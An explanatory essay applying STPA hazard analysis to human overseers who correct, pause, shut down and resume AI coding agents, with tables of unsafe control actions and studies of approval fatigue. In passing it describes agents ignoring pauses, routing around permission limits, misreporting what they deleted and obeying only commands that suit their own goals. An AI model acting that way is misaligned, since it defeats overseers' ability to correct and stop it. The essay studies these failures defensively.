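# How human overseers fail to correct, pause and shut down AI agents: an analysis by unsafe control actions

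## The control loop with a person as the controller

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it, and engineers now use it in aviation, car design, healthcare and nuclear power. An analyst goes through the commands that one part of a system can give another and works out when giving or not giving each one would be dangerous.

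That makes it well suited to analysing the oversight of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Usually a person or team has the power to correct the agent, pause it or shut it down. This overseer works at either the company that developed the agent or the one that runs it. But the overseer may not use these powers when it matters, or using them may not work. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to AI systems in general, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

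### Accidents in which nothing broke

In older methods of hazard analysis, engineers mostly take each component, work out what would happen if it failed, and estimate how likely that failure is. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook*, the standard guide to STPA, that this works only if failures are random, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Accidents can also happen without any component failing.

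Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines at the moment of landing, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and the software interpreted the resulting sensor signal as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a tutorial on the method, points out that every component did exactly what its designers had specified, but the designers had never compared those specifications with one another.

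People can be part of such an accident too. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed softly in Moscow in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed, as they always did, and applied high engine power to stop faster. That would have been the right command if the reversers had deployed, but without them the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

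Leveson's accident model, which underlies STPA, treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when no person or mechanism keeps the system within its safe limits, and a broken part is only one way that can happen. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They developed the method themselves and cite workshop talks as evidence, so it would be rash to rely on that claim. A more modest reason to use STPA on overseers is that it can account for a person who makes a bad decision for an understandable reason, which a list of component failures cannot.

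### The four steps, and a coding agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its production database, which holds live customer records, and asks it to convert the customer table to a new format. An engineer on duty oversees the run and can correct, pause, shut down or resume the agent.

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable; here it could be destroyed customer data, an outage or a leak. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard and the wind belongs to the surroundings. For the coding agent, three hazards will do:

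- H-1: The production database contains changes or deletions that nobody authorised.
- H-2: People outside the company can read customer records.
- H-3: The database stands half converted, with some records in the old format and some in the new.

The list includes H-3 because stopping an agent can also do damage. A table left half-converted may be worse than either the old table or the new one.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom, with commands running down the page and information running up. Third, the analyst identifies the unsafe control actions by asking when each command would lead to a hazard. The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would happen or why a good command would have no effect. Because the analysis starts from the losses, the analyst doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong.

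### Around the loop

In the control structure for the coding agent, the engineer is the controller, and the agent and the database it works on are the controlled process. The engineer's commands (correct, pause, shut down, resume) are control actions. Feedback is any information that comes back to the engineer, such as the agent's progress reports, the database logs, or an alert when deletions spike.

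The controller's process model is what it believes about the thing it controls, for instance that the agent is working on the customer table and is halfway through. Its control algorithm is how it gets from those beliefs to a command. A thermostat's algorithm is a fixed rule. An engineer relies on a written procedure, some training and a good deal of judgement, so *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces the algorithm with a "decision-making process" when the controller is human.

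One pass through the loop, in which any step can fail, might go like this. The agent starts deleting records that have nothing to do with the conversion. The database logs record the deletions, and an alert appears on the engineer's screen. The engineer reads the alert, concludes that something is wrong, and decides to pause the agent. The engineer presses a button, which sends the command through the software that runs the agent, and the agent stops issuing instructions. The engineer then sees no new activity in the logs and concludes that the pause has worked.

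The agent is also a controller, since it sends commands to the database and reads the results. The engineer is therefore in roughly the position of a flight crew supervising an autopilot, and has to track both what the agent is doing and what state the database is in. The engineer can learn about the database from its logs or from the agent's reports. The choice matters a lot, because an agent that deletes live records after mistaking the database for a test copy will report that it deleted test records.

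Thomas gives four conditions for control, taken from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. An overseer needs all four, but it is easy to provide only a way to affect the system and assume that is enough. An engineer who has a working pause button but can't see the database logs has no way of knowing when to press it.

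An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for the command exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not assume obedience. Commands can get lost, and the recipient can disregard them, sometimes for good reason. Research on corrigibility concerns whether an AI agent accepts correction and shutdown. In STPA, that acceptance is one of several conditions for a command to take effect.

### Unsafe control actions

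An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that, given or withheld in a particular context, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brake controller and the crew who can switch it off:

1. Not provided. The crew leave the brake controller on when the brakes are behaving abnormally.
2. Provided when it should not be. The crew switch it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function.
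3. Provided too early, too late or out of order. The crew switch it off before automatic braking has finished.
4. Stopped too soon or applied too long. The controller starts braking on time but lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The example for type 4 is about the brake controller because switching something off, like shutting down an agent, has no duration. But a pause lasts until someone lifts it, so an overseer can start one at the right moment and still end it too soon. An analyst could also catch this mistake by treating "pause" and "resume" as separate commands, which would make it a resume given too early, under type 3.

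Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, and it is hard to think of a fifth, because a controller can only fail to give a needed command or give one that is wrong for the context, badly timed or applied for the wrong duration. Commands with content also have subtypes, since the content can be too weak, too strong or misdirected. These subtypes hardly matter for a shutdown, but they do for a correction. "Be careful with deletions" and "do not delete anything" are both corrections, but only the second would stop the agent from deleting the customer table.

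Every UCA has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. For the coding agent, one would be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The duty engineer |
| Type | does not provide |
| Control action | the pause command |
| Context | while the agent is deleting production records outside its task |
| Link to hazard | [H-1] |

Whether a pause is safe depends on the context, and a command that was always unsafe would never have been included in the design. The context in a UCA has to state what is true, not what the controller believes. "The engineer does not pause the agent because she thinks it is working on a test copy" is badly formed because it combines the event with one possible explanation of it. An analyst who writes that explanation into the UCA is likely to miss any others.

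A UCA does not always end in disaster. The engineer may notice a minute later, or last night's backup may be good. Leveson and Thomas still list such cases because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup could also be bad. STPA therefore produces a list of UCAs to prevent, without estimating how often each one happens. Researchers have since drawn up tables of UCAs for the overseers of AI systems.

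Inverting each UCA gives a requirement, such as "the engineer must pause the agent when it deletes production records outside its task." Developers can build and test software to meet such a requirement, but there is little basis for expecting a person to meet it until someone has checked that the person could find out in time and would have reason to act.

### Four classes of loss scenario

That check is the business of the fourth step. The *STPA Handbook* has two broad kinds of scenario, those that explain why a controller gave an unsafe command and those that explain why a safe one was not carried out properly. Practitioners complained that this part felt ad hoc next to the tidy five-part form. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responded with a stricter scheme, which splits each kind in two. Applied to the missed pause, the four classes look like this:

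1. **Wrong decision on good feedback.** The log on the engineer's screen correctly shows deletions in the production database, and the engineer does not pause the agent. Perhaps the written procedure says nothing about that alert, or the engineer assumes that a colleague is dealing with it.
2. **Wrong decision on bad feedback.** The agent is deleting production records, but the engineer sees only a progress report that describes work on a test copy.
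3. **Right command not delivered.** The engineer presses pause, and the command gets stuck in a queue or goes to a different run.
4. **Command delivered, but the process does not respond as expected.** The pause reaches the agent, but a bulk deletion that it has already handed to the database runs to the end. Or the agent simply carries on.

The scheme works just as well when the controller is an organisation. Harrington's MIT thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), uses the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which can audit the makers of medical devices. If a maker's devices fall below standard, the agency may order no audit despite having accurate reports (class 1), or because its reports don't show the problem (class 2). It may order an audit that never takes place (class 3), or the audit may take place but the maker goes on producing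 unsafe devices (class 4).

An overseer usually has more than one source of information, which complicates the boundary between classes 1 and 2. Thomas counts a scenario as class 1 if some input correctly showed the true state, even if another input contradicted it. So if an engineer has an accurate log and a misleading progress report, and relies on the report, the case is class 1. Why the report was misleading is a class 2 question. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better logs would not help an engineer who already had good ones and believed something else.

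Failures of delivery and response can also cause bad decisions later. Leveson and Thomas warn that people who give a command tend to assume it has been carried out, and update their beliefs without noticing. An engineer who has pressed pause now believes the agent has paused, so if the command got lost, the engineer has less reason to look at the logs than before pressing the button.

Thomas reports that the scheme often revealed unknown flaws when tested on real projects. It has more steps and rules, which take longer to teach, but some of the work is quick. On one project, subject experts took under 15 minutes to say why a controller might make a given bad decision. If the answer is "the engineer believed the agent was on the test copy", the analyst still has to explain where that belief came from before there is anything to fix.

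### What goes on inside the person

When the controller is a person, that explanation soon involves psychology. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT thesis, France credited STPA with a more thoughtful view of human error than its predecessors, but complained that it gave no extensive guidance on why people behave as they do. France proposed modeling what happens inside the "controller" box.

*Engineering for Humans* (Green, Vernacchia, Sundaram and colleagues, 2016), a set of workshop slides by General Motors and MIT staff, including France, describes a human controller in three parts. The first is the process model, which consists of the person's beliefs about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. The second is how the person updates those beliefs, and the third is how they choose an action based on them. The analyst starts with an unsafe control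 action (UCA), identifies the beliefs relevant to it, looks for ways they could be wrong, and asks how they came to be wrong. Only then does the analyst examine how the person chose the action.

An engineer who does not pause the coding agent might have a false belief about state (the agent is working on a test copy), about behaviour (the agent always asks before it deletes anything) or about the environment (nobody uses the service at this hour). Any one of these beliefs could make waiting seem sensible, but each calls for a different repair. A clear label on the screen fixes the belief about the test copy, but it does not help an engineer who knows this is the live database and is waiting for the agent to ask permission.

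France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the model to the crash of Air France flight 447. The Airbus A330 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board (Salmon, Walker and Stanton, *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*). France and Thomas examined how the pilots controlled the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose, while trying to recover from the stall, and why unsafe behaviour could have seemed appropriate at the time.

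The flight shows why the three kinds of belief are worth keeping apart. According to Leveson and Thomas, a speed probe iced over, and the autopilot shut off because it could no longer determine the aircraft's speed. The electronic flight controls kept working but switched to a mode without stall protection. The aircraft's speed was now in doubt (state), the controls no longer worked as they normally do (behaviour), and ice outside had caused both problems (environment). A crew could have understood the ice and still been wrong about what the controls would now allow.

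The *STPA Handbook* came out a year after France's thesis and partly addresses the complaint. Its last appendix models the human controller and lists things that can go wrong, such as confusion about which mode the automation is in and overreliance on automation that is nearly always right. But Leveson and Thomas call the list far from exhaustive and recommend bringing in a human factors expert. Seven years later, Harrington still had much the same complaint, that analysts without human factors training may miss critical interactions between people and machines, and that engineers tend to think they don't need the training because they are human themselves.

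Harrington's own version of the model makes two further changes that suit an overseer well. First, people cannot attend to everything, so information on the screen may never become a belief. Second, a person responds according to their current goal, rather than a current mode as a machine does. Two clinicians with the same patient and test results may choose different treatments if one of them is trying to cut costs. Two engineers may likewise respond differently to the same alert if one of them has to finish the conversion by morning.

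### Why an unsafe control action is not a verdict

An unsafe control action (UCA) describes a command, a context and a hazard. Its five-part form does not record whether the controller should have known better, so the term is not an accusation, though it sounds like one. An engineer who trusts a false report and lets the agent run has committed a UCA, but may have done what any competent colleague would have done. In the fourth step, which presumes that the action made sense to the person, Harrington has the analyst explain why a controller would *reasonably* have chosen it.

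The reason is mostly practical. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when a real aircraft comes to a stop, so they kept pressing the pedals harder and longer than they needed to. The remedy was to change the software, rather than to blame or retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

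In 2017, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. Harrington notes that the unit was badly understaffed, and that the nurse was a "floater" who moved between departments and had less experience in that one. Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers who had arranged the staffing faced no comparable scrutiny. An analysis that stopped at the nurse's mistake would have left the staffing unchanged for the next shift. STPA does not excuse carelessness, however, and it cannot settle whether the charge was just.

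## The overseer's commands and how each can be unsafe

Three published analyses list unsafe control actions (UCAs) for people who can stop an AI system. They agree fairly well about stops that are never made, made late or made without reason, but differ on whether a stop can last the wrong length of time. None of them covers an overseer who can correct, pause, shut down and resume.

### Three published tables

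*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci et al.) analyses a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. The software engineer who works with the agent and a separate safety and security team can each kill a running instance of the agent. The engineer can also send it chat commands and change its permissions, and the safety team can replace its output with output from a more trusted model.

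*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) includes a table row for a developer team that can shut down a whole deployment if the agent sends data outside the company. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a generic loop in which a person controls a system containing an AI, then applies it to an invented case in which an intelligence agency's agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats.

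| Command | Not given | Given without need | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer kills the coding agent | It no longer responds in chat | It is operating normally | Too late, after several refusals; too early, before it is clearly unresponsive | Blank |
| Safety team kills the coding agent | It is giving dangerous or harmful outputs | It is operating normally | Too late, after the harmful outputs | Blank |
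| Developer team shuts down the deployment | Data is leaving the company | No data has left | Team delays after an attempt | Shutdown goes on too long after the investigation |
| Controllers withdraw or modify the chat monitor | It is inadequate | The update was unnecessary | Too late | Controllers believe it is safe and reinstate it |

The engineer and the safety team can both kill the coding agent, but on different grounds. The engineer's entries cover an agent that stops responding, and the safety team's cover harmful output. Taken literally, the engineer's entries give no reason to kill an agent that answers every message while deleting the wrong records. The engineer is supposed to send chat commands when the model is "not completing task as specified", and to kill the agent later, if it refuses. That order is reasonable for a slow task, but an agent can delete many records while the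 engineer is still sending it messages.

Letting two people issue the same command also has a drawback. Leveson and Thomas note that several operators who can each abort an operation directly may act faster than a chain of command, but that each may assume another will do it.

The generic table in Barrett and colleagues lists "Continued AI Operation / Kill Switch" as a single control action that can be missing or last for the wrong length of time. The explanation given is that the AI has its own goals and obeys only commands that do not interfere with them. But this describes an agent disregarding a command, which the overseer could have issued at the right moment. The overseer has made a mistake only if they were counting on obedience and made no other arrangement.

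### The nearly empty column

Carlucci and colleagues leave the duration column blank for all seven of their commands. This is correct for killing an instance, because a kill has no duration, just as switching off an aircraft's brake controller has none. If the controller stays off too long, an analyst following the *STPA Handbook* will list that under "power on", as a command that came late or never came.

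This only works if the table has a "power on" row. The table by Carlucci and colleagues has no resume command, although two of their system requirements forbid the agent to resume until someone has validated its safeguards or changed the architecture. The table also doesn't assign anyone to decide whether this has happened. Permission changes also have a duration, so an engineer who removes write access could restore it too soon. The handbook advises analysts to check every entry they have marked as not applicable, and the entry for the duration of permission changes is probably wrong.

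Mylius treats a shutdown as an action with a duration, so he can list one that lasts too long. He has no entry for restoring a deployment too soon. Only Barrett and colleagues include that mistake, in the chat monitor example, but they word it as a belief, in which the human controller "believes the AI agent is safe for use" and reinstates it. A well-formed entry would describe the controller reinstating the agent while the agent still misses bomb threats.

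The same gap appears outside these tables. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It sets out a scale of interventions, from throttling through pausing and isolation to termination, but no matching scale for returning the agent to operation. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume.

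### What the four commands do

A table for the coding agent that converts a company's customer records needs definitions that distinguish the overseer's commands. A pause stops the agent from issuing new instructions but preserves its notes and its place in the task. A shutdown ends the run. A resume command lets a paused run continue. A correction changes what the agent does, or undoes what it has done, without ending the run.

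Even a plain stop command can work in different ways. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a harness, the software that runs an agent and its tools, can handle one. It can kill all running tools at once, which is clean but loses partial work, or let background work continue, provided the model is told about it. An engineer who issues a stop without knowing which of these the company chose cannot predict what state a database will be in afterwards.

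A pause can be unsafe when the agent is waiting for approval to run a step. If the pause closes the approval request, the harness may report to the agent that someone denied the step and that it should not retry. When the run resumes, the agent avoids a step that nobody objected to, so the pause has accidentally become a correction. If the request instead stays on the screen after the pause, a late click on "allow" runs the step.

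Corrections come in at least four kinds, and they act on different parts of the loop.

A **chat instruction** works only if the agent reads it and changes its plan. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or gave answers that fitted the old request. Further messages generally helped, though unevenly. An engineer who types "leave the billing table alone" therefore needs to check what the agent does next, because an acknowledgement is weak evidence that the plan has changed.

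**Reduced permissions** limit the agent's tools, so they do not depend on the agent's understanding, but they can still fail. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent that keeps its old permissions through a cached credential issued before the engineer changed the policy. They also describe an agent that responds to a restriction by finding another, possibly less safe, route to the same result.

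A **rollback** acts on the database and files. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's local environment and records, for each change to a remote service, an action that would undo it. To roll back, the system restores the snapshot and carries out the undo actions. The system adds about 3% overhead. Rollback would help with unauthorised changes and half-converted tables, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer record to an outsider. It can also be what Carlucci and colleagues call a correction that compounds the damage. For example, restoring last night's copy of the customer table would erase any changes customers made this morning.

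**Retraining** changes the model, which affects later runs. The developer usually does it, so the duty engineer could at most ask for it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an update can interact with what a model has already learned in ways that are hard to predict. In their chat monitor example, even adding a keyword might make the agent flag far too much or lower its overall accuracy.

If the coding agent is deleting the wrong records now, removing its delete permission is the best of the four options. The agent might miss a chat message, and retraining would come far too late. A rollback alone would leave the agent free to delete the same records again.

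### The coding agent's table

This section uses the three hazards from the running example: unauthorised changes or deletions in the production database (H-1), outsiders being able to read customer records (H-2), and a half-converted database (H-3).

| Command | Not given | Given when it should not be | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
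| **Correct** | The engineer does not correct the agent while its plan includes changes to the wrong table. [H-1] | The engineer takes away write permission while the agent is correctly converting a batch of records. [H-3] | The engineer tells the agent to leave the billing table alone after it has begun changing that table. [H-1] | The engineer gives back delete permission while the agent's plan still includes deletions outside its task. [H-1] |
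| **Pause** | The engineer does not pause the agent while it is deleting production records outside its task. [H-1] | The engineer pauses the agent when it is working correctly and is halfway through writing a batch. [H-3] | The engineer pauses the agent only after it has deleted records outside its task. [H-1] | The engineer ends the pause while the agent is still set to delete records outside its task. [H-1] |
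| **Shut down** | The engineer does not shut down the agent when it keeps copying customer records to a public site despite a pause. [H-2] | The engineer shuts down the agent when it is working correctly and the table is half converted. [H-3] | The engineer shuts down the agent only after it has copied customer records to a public site. [H-2] | Not applicable: a shutdown is a single event. |
| **Resume** | The engineer does not resume the agent after the repair, while the table stands half converted. [H-3] | The engineer resumes the agent when its notes describe a database that a colleague has since changed. [H-3] | The engineer resumes the agent before restoring the records that the conversion needs. [H-3] | Not applicable: resuming is a single event. |

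The four columns are a complete list, but the entries in the cells are not. Another analyst could choose a different context for the same cell, and a real analysis would put several entries in most cells. Some entries could also go in more than one place. A pause that lasts too long is listed here as a missing resume command, and listing it under both commands would add nothing. A resume command can't undo a needless shutdown, so the table the agent was converting stays half converted until someone starts a new run.

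Six of the fourteen entries lead to H-3. Without it, they would have no hazard to link to, and the published tables seem to have a similar gap. None of the eight hazards in Carlucci and colleagues is a job left half done. They instead link the needless kill to safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities and to a task beyond what the company has validated, but it is hard to see how killing a healthy agent would cause either. In the shutdown row, Mylius gives hazards only for the late shutdown. Leveson and Thomas say that an important UCA with no hazard to link to may mean that the analyst has missed a hazard. Both lists seem to be about what a running agent can do, which leaves little room for the harm from stopping one.

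### Stopping an agent that was doing its job

Perez uses the escalator to show that even the simplest stop can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and because it works immediately, the sudden stop can injure riders.

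Carlucci and colleagues list several ways a false stop of an AI agent can start: a monitor flags harmless output, the overseer acts on information that is out of date, or a kill command goes to the wrong instance. A misdirected kill command stops a healthy agent and leaves the faulty one running, so it causes both a false stop and a missed stop, while the overseer believes the problem is over.

They also describe over-correction, in which an earlier failure leads the overseer to make the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent at the company deleted live records last month and the engineer on duty was slow to react. This month the engineer pauses the agent at every deletion. A conversion has to delete old-format records as it goes, so the engineer pauses the agent all day, nearly always unnecessarily.

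The harm from a false stop depends a good deal on its timing. Many operations delete something before replacing it. An agent that is working correctly might delete a batch of customer records in the old format and then write them in the new one. If an engineer stops it between the two steps, those customers have no record in either format.

An agent that stops suddenly may also leave its locks in place. A lock reserves part of a database or a file so that two programs don't change it at once. If the lock is never released, other programs keep waiting for it. For example, customers might be unable to update their addresses because an agent that no longer exists still has the table locked. Many databases release locks when a connection closes, but a lock file or a reservation in some other service can outlast the agent.

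A stop can also interrupt work unrelated to the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the tasks it has started, so a proper shutdown has to find and end those too. If the records of who started each task are incomplete, the overseer may have to stop unrelated tasks as well. A more thorough shutdown can therefore do more harm when it is triggered by mistake.

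A shutdown can also add work for whoever resumes the task. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had another agent take over. Some successors received only the files as the first agent had left them, while others also got its full record or a set of notes. When the successor was the same model as the first agent, it took a median of 99 steps with the files alone and 41 with the full record. Across three successor models, having some record cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59%, but the effect on how many tasks they solved was smaller and less consistent. All the successors were taking over interrupted work, so the experiment measures the extra work caused by losing the record, not by the interruption itself. This is a fair reason for an unsure overseer to pause first, since a pause keeps the record and a shutdown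 may not.

The longest-lasting harm from a false stop may be the loss of trust. Carlucci and colleagues note that after a false stop, people are less likely to issue the next legitimate one or to comply with it. An engineer who halted a healthy conversion and spent the night repairing the table will want to be surer next time, and colleagues may start asking for a second opinion before anyone stops the agent. So a policy of stopping at the slightest doubt can lead to missed stops a few months later, although none of these analyses measures how strong the effect is.

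It can also be hard to establish that a stop was false. People often discover a missed stop through the damage, but they can't see what a stopped agent would have done. Perez describes a dispute of this sort over whole models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages after the company had trained a filter against the method. Whether the stop was needed depends on what users would have done in those weeks, which nobody can now observe.

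This also limits what incident records can show. Perez analyzed 1,213 cases of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them, which is good evidence that harmful systems often keep running. The cases are little help in estimating how common false stops are, because a collection of harms done by AI will mostly leave out systems that were working properly when someone briefly switched them off.

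A high cost of false stops can also lead to missed ones, because it raises the level of suspicion needed to justify stopping. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is doing serious harm, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping, which the company pays either way. Stopping is worth it on average when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the loss would be $500,000 and a stop costs $5,000, the engineer should stop once the chance of harm exceeds 1%. If a stop is likely to wreck the table and costs $100,000, the engineer should wait until the chance exceeds 20%, and by then the agent may have finished. Reducing the cost of stopping is therefore a way to get people to stop earlier without requiring more courage from them.

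### Turning entries into requirements

The missed pause has already given one requirement, that the engineer must pause the agent when it deletes production records outside its task. Inverting the needless pause gives a second:

- The engineer must not pause the agent when it is working correctly and is halfway through writing a batch.

Both requirements are sensible, but they are hard to satisfy together because the engineer has to know within seconds whether a deletion belongs to the task and how far the current batch has got. Even a justified pause can land in the middle of a batch and leave the table half converted, and more training would not help much with that.

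It is better to change the software so that the second requirement hardly matters. Databases already have transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent converts each batch in one transaction, a pause in the middle returns that batch to the old format. *Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. It holds back irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, and it can abort and roll back before then. In its tests, rollback took a median of about four milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. The rollback tests followed only five fixed sequences of steps, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how well it would work on a messy production database.

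The designers must then ensure that the system can stop at any point without leaving a batch half written. Carlucci and colleagues say more broadly that the architecture must not create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it rarely gives enough detail to determine what a safe state is. Based on the coding agent's hazards, a stop is safe if it leaves no unauthorised changes, no exposed records and no batch in two formats.

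Inverting an entry for resuming gives a third requirement:

- The engineer must not resume the agent when its notes describe a database that a colleague has since changed.

*Safe AI Evaluation* calls for similar steps before a restart: checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state that the system will reuse. Here too, software can do part of the work by comparing the database with the agent's last record of it and preventing the agent from resuming if they differ.

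Some requirements need a number. To prevent late braking, Leveson and Thomas write that the controller must act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and leave engineers to fill in the figure. The time limit for pausing the agent depends on how fast it deletes records and how quickly an alert reaches the engineer.

### How far to trust such a table

Two competent analysts would not produce the same table, as Carlucci and colleagues say of their own work, because drawing the system's boundary and deciding who counts as a controller require judgement. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance of the same model to group them into general types, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

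Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared the results of 30 expert analysts using three methods, including CAST, the counterpart of STPA for past accidents. All three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability, though analysts agreed with each other significantly more when using CAST than when using either of the others. The result applies only loosely to STPA, because CAST starts from a known accident. If anything, I would expect less agreement about accidents that haven't happened yet.

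Carlucci and colleagues reply that such methods are meant to make judgements open to inspection and cannot remove them. The duration column supports this. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both their analysis and that of Barrett and colleagues, yet only Barrett and colleagues include an entry for an agent that comes back too soon. Anyone can spot this inconsistency because one table has a blank where the other has an entry. An unstructured list of worries would not have shown the gap.

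STPA also gives no probabilities. A company can't use the table for the coding agent to decide whether to spend its money on preventing missed pauses or false ones, and the method can't supply the value of *p* that the arithmetic above needs. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because, they say, public information offers no basis for a ranking and numbers would give a false impression of rigour. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate tool where data is sparse and the possible harm severe, because quantitative methods can fail for events with no precedent.

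That argument is persuasive for a catastrophe that has never happened, but much less so for everyday stops. A company that runs coding agents all year will pause them often enough to count the pauses, check afterwards how many were needed, and record what was lost through each one. Carlucci and colleagues accept this by leaving the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident histories. The company can then use the table as a list of things to measure.

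The hardest doubt is whether Barrett and colleagues' framework can be applied to systems far more capable than today's. They call this an open question and say that there can be no evidence yet. As an analogy, they say that STPA has helped to analyse organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. But they concede that an AI may differ from a human organisation in its speed and in how far it can scale up deception.

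Barrett and colleagues argue that trying to draw a control structure for such a system could be useful even if the system turns out to be uncontrollable, because the attempt could show designers that they should not build it. This is a good argument if the failure is visible on paper, for instance because no command could arrive in time. It is weaker if the system can act in ways the analyst has not thought of, since the table would then look complete and the engineer would still appear to have a working pause button.

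## Why overseers approve what they should stop

An engineer can have the information needed to recognise a dangerous command and still let the agent run it. In Thomas's scheme this is a class 1 scenario, a wrong decision despite good feedback. It is the easiest kind of missed stop to study, because a researcher can show someone a dangerous command and record what they do.

Most of the evidence comes from permission prompts. Before a coding agent takes a risky step, the software that runs it pauses the agent, shows the user the proposed command and waits for a click on "allow" or "deny". Of the overseer's four commands, "allow" is therefore a resume and "deny" is a correction. Missed stops should be rare, because the step can't go ahead if the user does nothing, but people click "allow" on nearly everything.

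### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance decline

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or says without checking it enough. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been right. Vigilance decline means that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review in *Human Factors* treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention, and in practice they can be hard to tell apart.

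Suppose the coding agent asks to delete some records and says they are test data, but the command names the production database. An engineer with automation bias reads the command, notices the name and accepts the agent's explanation anyway. A complacent engineer doesn't read the command, because the last two hundred were fine. An engineer whose vigilance has declined reads it but, after two hours of reviewing commands, doesn't notice the word "production".

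All three engineers' approvals look the same in the log, but the engineers need different help. A break would help the tired engineer but not the one who believes the agent. Vigilance can also decline in someone who trusts nothing, such as a guard watching an empty car park, whereas complacency depends on a good track record. Developers tend to call all of these problems "approval fatigue", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

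A slower problem is the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when they are needed. An engineer who has left every conversion to the agent for a year may have forgotten what a normal one looks like, and then reading the prompts carefully would not help much.

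Overseers can also approve bad work while paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. An observer who measured only how busy they were would have rated their oversight highly.

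### One dangerous command per tester

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), published by the coding agent's maker, Anthropic, reports an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

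The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model checks commands in place of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

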